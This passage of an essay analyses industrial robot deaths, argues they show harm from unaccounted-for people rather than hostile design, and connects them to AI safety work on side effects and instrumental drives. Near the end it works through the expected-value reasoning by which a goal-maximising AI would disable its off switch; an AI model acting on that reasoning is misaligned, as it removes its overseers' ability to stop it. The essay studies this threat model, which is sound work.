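The retellings of the threat story in a law journal, a national magazine and a technology site aren't independent, so their agreement doesn't establish the story. The journal and the magazine both cite Hallevy as their source. The technology site, VentureBeat, gives no source for the story but discusses Hallevy's book.

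### Four things that "obstacle" can mean

The threat story is one form of a broader claim that robots have treated people as obstacles. In ordinary speech, an obstacle may be something to push aside, but in robotics it is something the software steers around or stops for, so a person is usually safer if the robot's software registers them as one. A robot can also hit someone without having any data about them, or because they set off a sensor meant for something else.

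| What the control system does | What it needs | Deaths that fit |
|---|---|---|
| Has no data about the person | Nothing beyond an ordinary program | The mould setter in Michigan, Wanda Holbrook, and probably Urada |
| Receives the signal for a workpiece when a person is there | A sensor that responds to both | The Nebraska carousel, the Australian palletiser, and probably the man holding a box in Goseong in 2023 |
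| Detects a person and stops or steers away | A sensor for people and a rule for avoiding them | None while the detection works; the forklift death in Washington State happened outside the sensor's field |
| Represents the person as an impediment and acts to remove them | A model of the person, a prediction of how they affect the task, and a choice between actions | None |

The best evidence that a machine can harm without being designed to comes from cases where the control system had no data about the victim. In the Holbrook case, a sensor apparently signalled, falsely, that a fixture held no trailer hitch. The signal would have been the same whether or not she was there. VentureBeat also describes the death of Ramji Lal at a factory in Manesar, India, in 2015. He came up behind a robot and adjusted a piece of sheet metal it was carrying, and welding sticks attached to its arm pierced him.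 Coworkers said his mistake was to approach from behind. That may have been the more dangerous side, but the article doesn't indicate that the robot could detect anyone from the front either.

In the Nebraska accident, the control system's only signal for a waiting box was a broken light beam, and the young operator's foot broke the beam. The system had no separate category for people, so it could not have misjudged which category he belonged to, although the phrase "mistaking a person for a workpiece" suggests that kind of error.

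A simple test for telling these accidents from a deliberate removal is whether the arm would have moved differently if the victim had been standing a metre to one side. If it would have made the same movement through empty air, it wasn't responding to the person, but if it would have moved sideways to reach them, that would need explaining. The robot that killed the mould setter was on its way to fetch the next plastic part, and would have made the same trip with nobody on top of the machine. In Nebraska, the platform did respond to the operator, but it went to the place where boxes wait, as it would have for a box. No account of Urada's death, including Hallevy's, describes the arm following him.

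#### The robot that kept pushing

The Michigan die-casting death of 1984 is harder to classify. The robot met resistance from a man's chest and kept pressing. According to Sanderson and colleagues, it was still trying to finish its programmed path. A critic could fairly call that an attempt to push an obstacle out of the way.

How a joint controller works makes this less convincing. In its simplest form, the controller sets the turning force in proportion to the remaining error:

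τ = k × (θ₁ − θ₂)

Here τ is the turning force, θ₁ is the angle that the program calls for, θ₂ is the angle that the joint has reached, and k is a constant that the engineers choose. Take k as 200 newton-metres per degree, purely for illustration. If something stops the joint 3 degrees short, the drive applies:

200 × 3 = 600 newton-metres

One metre along the arm from the joint, that is a force of 600 newtons, over four times the 140 newtons that the 2016 specification allows against a pinned chest. Many controllers add a term that grows for as long as the error lasts, so the force can increase while the arm is stuck.

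When a person is in the way, the only thing in the formula that changes is the gap between the joint's target angle and its actual angle. A jammed casting or a stiff bearing would produce the same gap and the same push. The controller registers that the joint is short of its target, but not what is holding it back.

Hallevy's article lists five features of an intelligent entity, taken from the AI researcher Roger Schank. The last is creativity, which here means trying something else when a first attempt fails. Hallevy writes that a fly that hits a window pane keeps flying at the glass, whereas an intelligent robot would try the door. The die-casting robot kept pressing towards the same position, as the fly does, so it would fail his test of intelligence for such machines.

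### From the deaths to a general claim

The more careful argument doesn't need the threat story. It runs as follows:

- **First premise:** nobody built these robots to harm people.
- **Second premise:** the robots killed people while carrying out a programmed task.
- **Conclusion:** a machine can therefore do harm without a harmful design.

The first premise holds for every industrial robot described so far, since they were designed to move castings or stack boxes, not to harm people. It doesn't hold for the robotic anti-aircraft cannon that Schneier and Ottenheimer include, which killed nine South African soldiers in 2007, possibly because of a software failure. Nobody meant the cannon to kill those soldiers, but it was a weapon, so it can't show that a machine built for peaceful work may kill.

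The second premise is less secure, because some robots were not following their programs. *The Prospects and Introduction of Industrial Robots* (1983), a paper on the car industry, describes the "crazy motion" of early machines. Some stored their programs on magnetic drums, and when the drum motors were defective, the robots crushed the workpiece and damaged themselves. In 1987, a Japanese labour ministry official told reporters that robots had killed ten people in nine years. Six of them died when a robot moved unexpectedly, such as by turning left instead of right, according to the Associated Press report *Japan Workers Killed by Industrial Robots*.

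It is hard to tell how many of those six deaths involved a malfunction, since an unexpected movement may still be one the robot was programmed to make. The official's description of the ten deaths included both malfunctioning robots and robots that people had operated incorrectly. Layne's American figures don't settle this either, because they show whether the robot was moving under its own power but not whether the movement was correct.

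The argument can still hold despite this uncertainty because it claims only that a machine can harm without being designed to. One good case is enough to show this, and the mould setter's death, which involved no fault and no restart, is such a case. Urada's death is more famous but a much weaker example, because the accounts disagree over whether the robot was in the middle of its cycle.

Deaths from malfunctions also show that a machine can kill without anyone wanting it to, but they support a different lesson. If the arm moved because a drum motor failed, the remedy is a more reliable motor. Greater reliability would not help if the arm was following its program, because the robot would make the same movement again.

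Much simpler things than robots can also harm people without being designed to. People fall down stairs, and boilers have exploded. But a robot starts moving by itself, sometimes long after the last human command. Unlike a staircase, it also has a task, and it may kill someone while making exactly the movement its engineers specified for that task.

### Harmful designs and defective designs

The phrase "harmful design" is ambiguous in this argument. The first premise is about what the designers intended, but a reader can easily take the conclusion to mean that nothing was wrong with the design, which doesn't follow. If engineers leave a foreseeable hazard unguarded, their design is at fault even if they meant no harm.

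The measures that could have prevented these deaths were mostly ordinary. NIOSH's *Request for Assistance in Preventing the Injury of Workers by Robots* (1984) recommended barriers with interlocked gates and, as a backup, motion sensors, light curtains or floor sensors that stop the robot. Sanderson and colleagues wanted the main control panel and the panels of associated equipment outside the robot's work envelope. If Urada pressed a start button after climbing the fence, as Honda reports, the button's position was also a design decision.

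Reuters' *Robots May Imperil Safety, Group Warns* reported in 1985 that the International Labour Organization, the United Nations agency for work, blamed most robot accidents on human error. The agency cited a Japanese death in 1981, evidently Urada's. Its view could be used to defend the designers, but it also told designers to build in protection for cases where people or robots stray into each other's space, and to make a robot give a signal if it starts up near a worker. The two positions are consistent, because designers can plan for errors that people often make.

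The better defence is that hindsight makes every design look defective. After any accident someone can name a sensor or a fence that would have prevented it, and if that proved a fault, no fatal machine could count as well designed. A fairer test is whether the designers should have foreseen the danger and could have reduced it at reasonable cost with the technology of the time. Akashi does better on this test than its reputation suggests, since it had a fence, a warning and a power cut-off. Its designers had planned for someone opening the fence. It is debatable whether in 1981 they should also have planned for someone climbing it, but less debatable for a cell built after several workers had died that way.

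The safety pole at the die-casting plant did harm even though it was designed for safety, which makes it particularly hard to separate good intentions from bad design in this case.

These deaths therefore support a narrower conclusion, that a machine can kill people without anyone intending it and without any component failing if the people who specify its task and surroundings do not account for someone who may be there. The surroundings matter because the robot arm itself may be sound. In the mould setter's case, the defect was the unguarded space above the moulding machine, which the robot's manufacturer may never have seen.

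This version is less surprising than "machines can harm without harmful design", but the evidence supports it. It also leaves the people involved responsible. A company can't excuse an unguarded robot, or an uncovered lift shaft, by showing that nobody meant it to hurt anyone.

### What carries over to more capable machines

Arguments about AI safety often begin from a similar idea. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016) defines accidents as unintended and harmful behaviour that can result from poor design, which avoids confusing a defect with a motive. One problem it describes is negative side effects. In its example, a robot has to carry a box across a room with a vase in the way. If the robot's objective mentions only the box, nothing in it penalizes the robot for breaking the vase.

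A small calculation shows the mechanism. Suppose the direct route takes 10 seconds and breaks the vase, and a detour takes 14 seconds and doesn't. The robot chooses the route with the higher score:

score = −t − λ × d

Here t is the time in seconds, d is 1 if the vase breaks and 0 if it doesn't, and λ is the penalty the designers set for breaking it. If they forgot the vase, λ is zero. The direct route then scores −10 and the detour −14, so the robot takes the direct route and breaks the vase. With a penalty of 20, the direct route scores −30 and the robot takes the detour. Any penalty above 4 has this effect. With a penalty of 3, the direct route scores −13, so the robot still breaks the vase even though the designers remembered it.

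Robot deaths are real examples of harm by a machine whose program did not account for people. The moulding robot's program dealt with a mould, a part and a conveyor, and it ran the same way when a man put his head in the way. Many discussions of side effects rely on imagined cases, so real cases that have been investigated are useful.

The two robots differ in how their routes are chosen. Amodei and colleagues' robot finds the destructive shortcut by comparing options, and might surprise its designers. The moulding robot followed the only path an engineer had programmed. A penalty for hitting people would have had no effect, because the robot did not score its options. An engineer could have read the program and drawn every movement on the floor before anyone died, which may be impossible for a system that works out its own plans.

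A second difference is that a conventional robot has no data about people and no goal that takes them into account. The two gaps always occur together, so these deaths can't show which one matters more. Many warnings about advanced AI concern a system with only the second gap. It has information about people and what will hurt them, but its objective gives their safety too little weight. Better sensors could have saved several of the workers described earlier, but they wouldn't correct such an objective.

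#### Planning and resistance to being stopped

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), Steve Omohundro goes well beyond the claim that omissions are dangerous. He argues that a sufficiently advanced system with almost any goal, even playing chess, will tend to protect itself, acquire resources and resist being switched off unless its designers take special care. Nobody has to program these tendencies, because they help the system achieve its goal. Nick Bostrom develops the idea in *Superintelligence* (2014), arguing that the same intermediate steps can be useful for very different final goals, so a highly capable system could endanger people while pursuing a harmless goal, such as making paper clips.

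The reasoning about switching off can also be put in numbers. Suppose a system values finishing its task at 1 and not finishing at 0, and predicts a 10% chance that someone will switch it off first. If it leaves the switch alone, its expected score is:

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9

If the system can disable the switch without penalty and will then certainly finish, its expected score is 1. A system that only maximises the score disables the switch. The argument assumes that the system can predict and prevent the shutdown, and that nothing in its goal counts against preventing it.

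Industrial robots satisfy none of these conditions. Their controllers don't predict that someone will press the emergency stop, and they have no actions for preventing it. *The Prospects and Introduction of Industrial Robots* describes early car-plant robots that crushed themselves, so those robots weren't protecting themselves either.

In the following cases, the robot did not act to keep itself running, although a summary alone can make some of the deaths look like resistance. Urada's colleagues couldn't stop the robot because they were unfamiliar with its controls. Rescuers in Michigan couldn't move a robot with its teach pendant because they had difficulty operating the pendant. Other machines have restarted after people thought they had stopped them, because signals or reset buttons worked as designed.

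Omohundro's claim is about systems that plan, so the behavior of robots that repeat stored movements is not evidence for or against it. A controller that can't predict a shutdown would never resist one, whether he is right or wrong. The fact that no industrial robot has resisted being switched off in decades of use therefore doesn't show that the warnings are exaggerated either.

The remedies also don't automatically carry over to systems that search for ways to reach a goal. A fence works well against a conventional robot partly because the robot doesn't look for gaps. If the arm can't reach beyond the fence, the designer has to worry mainly about people getting in. A system that searches for ways to reach a goal may plan around a barrier, so whoever builds the barrier has to consider what the system might try. Evidence on how goal-directed AI agents behave has to come from sources other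 than these deaths, such as the August 2026 report on the Hugging Face incident by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems.
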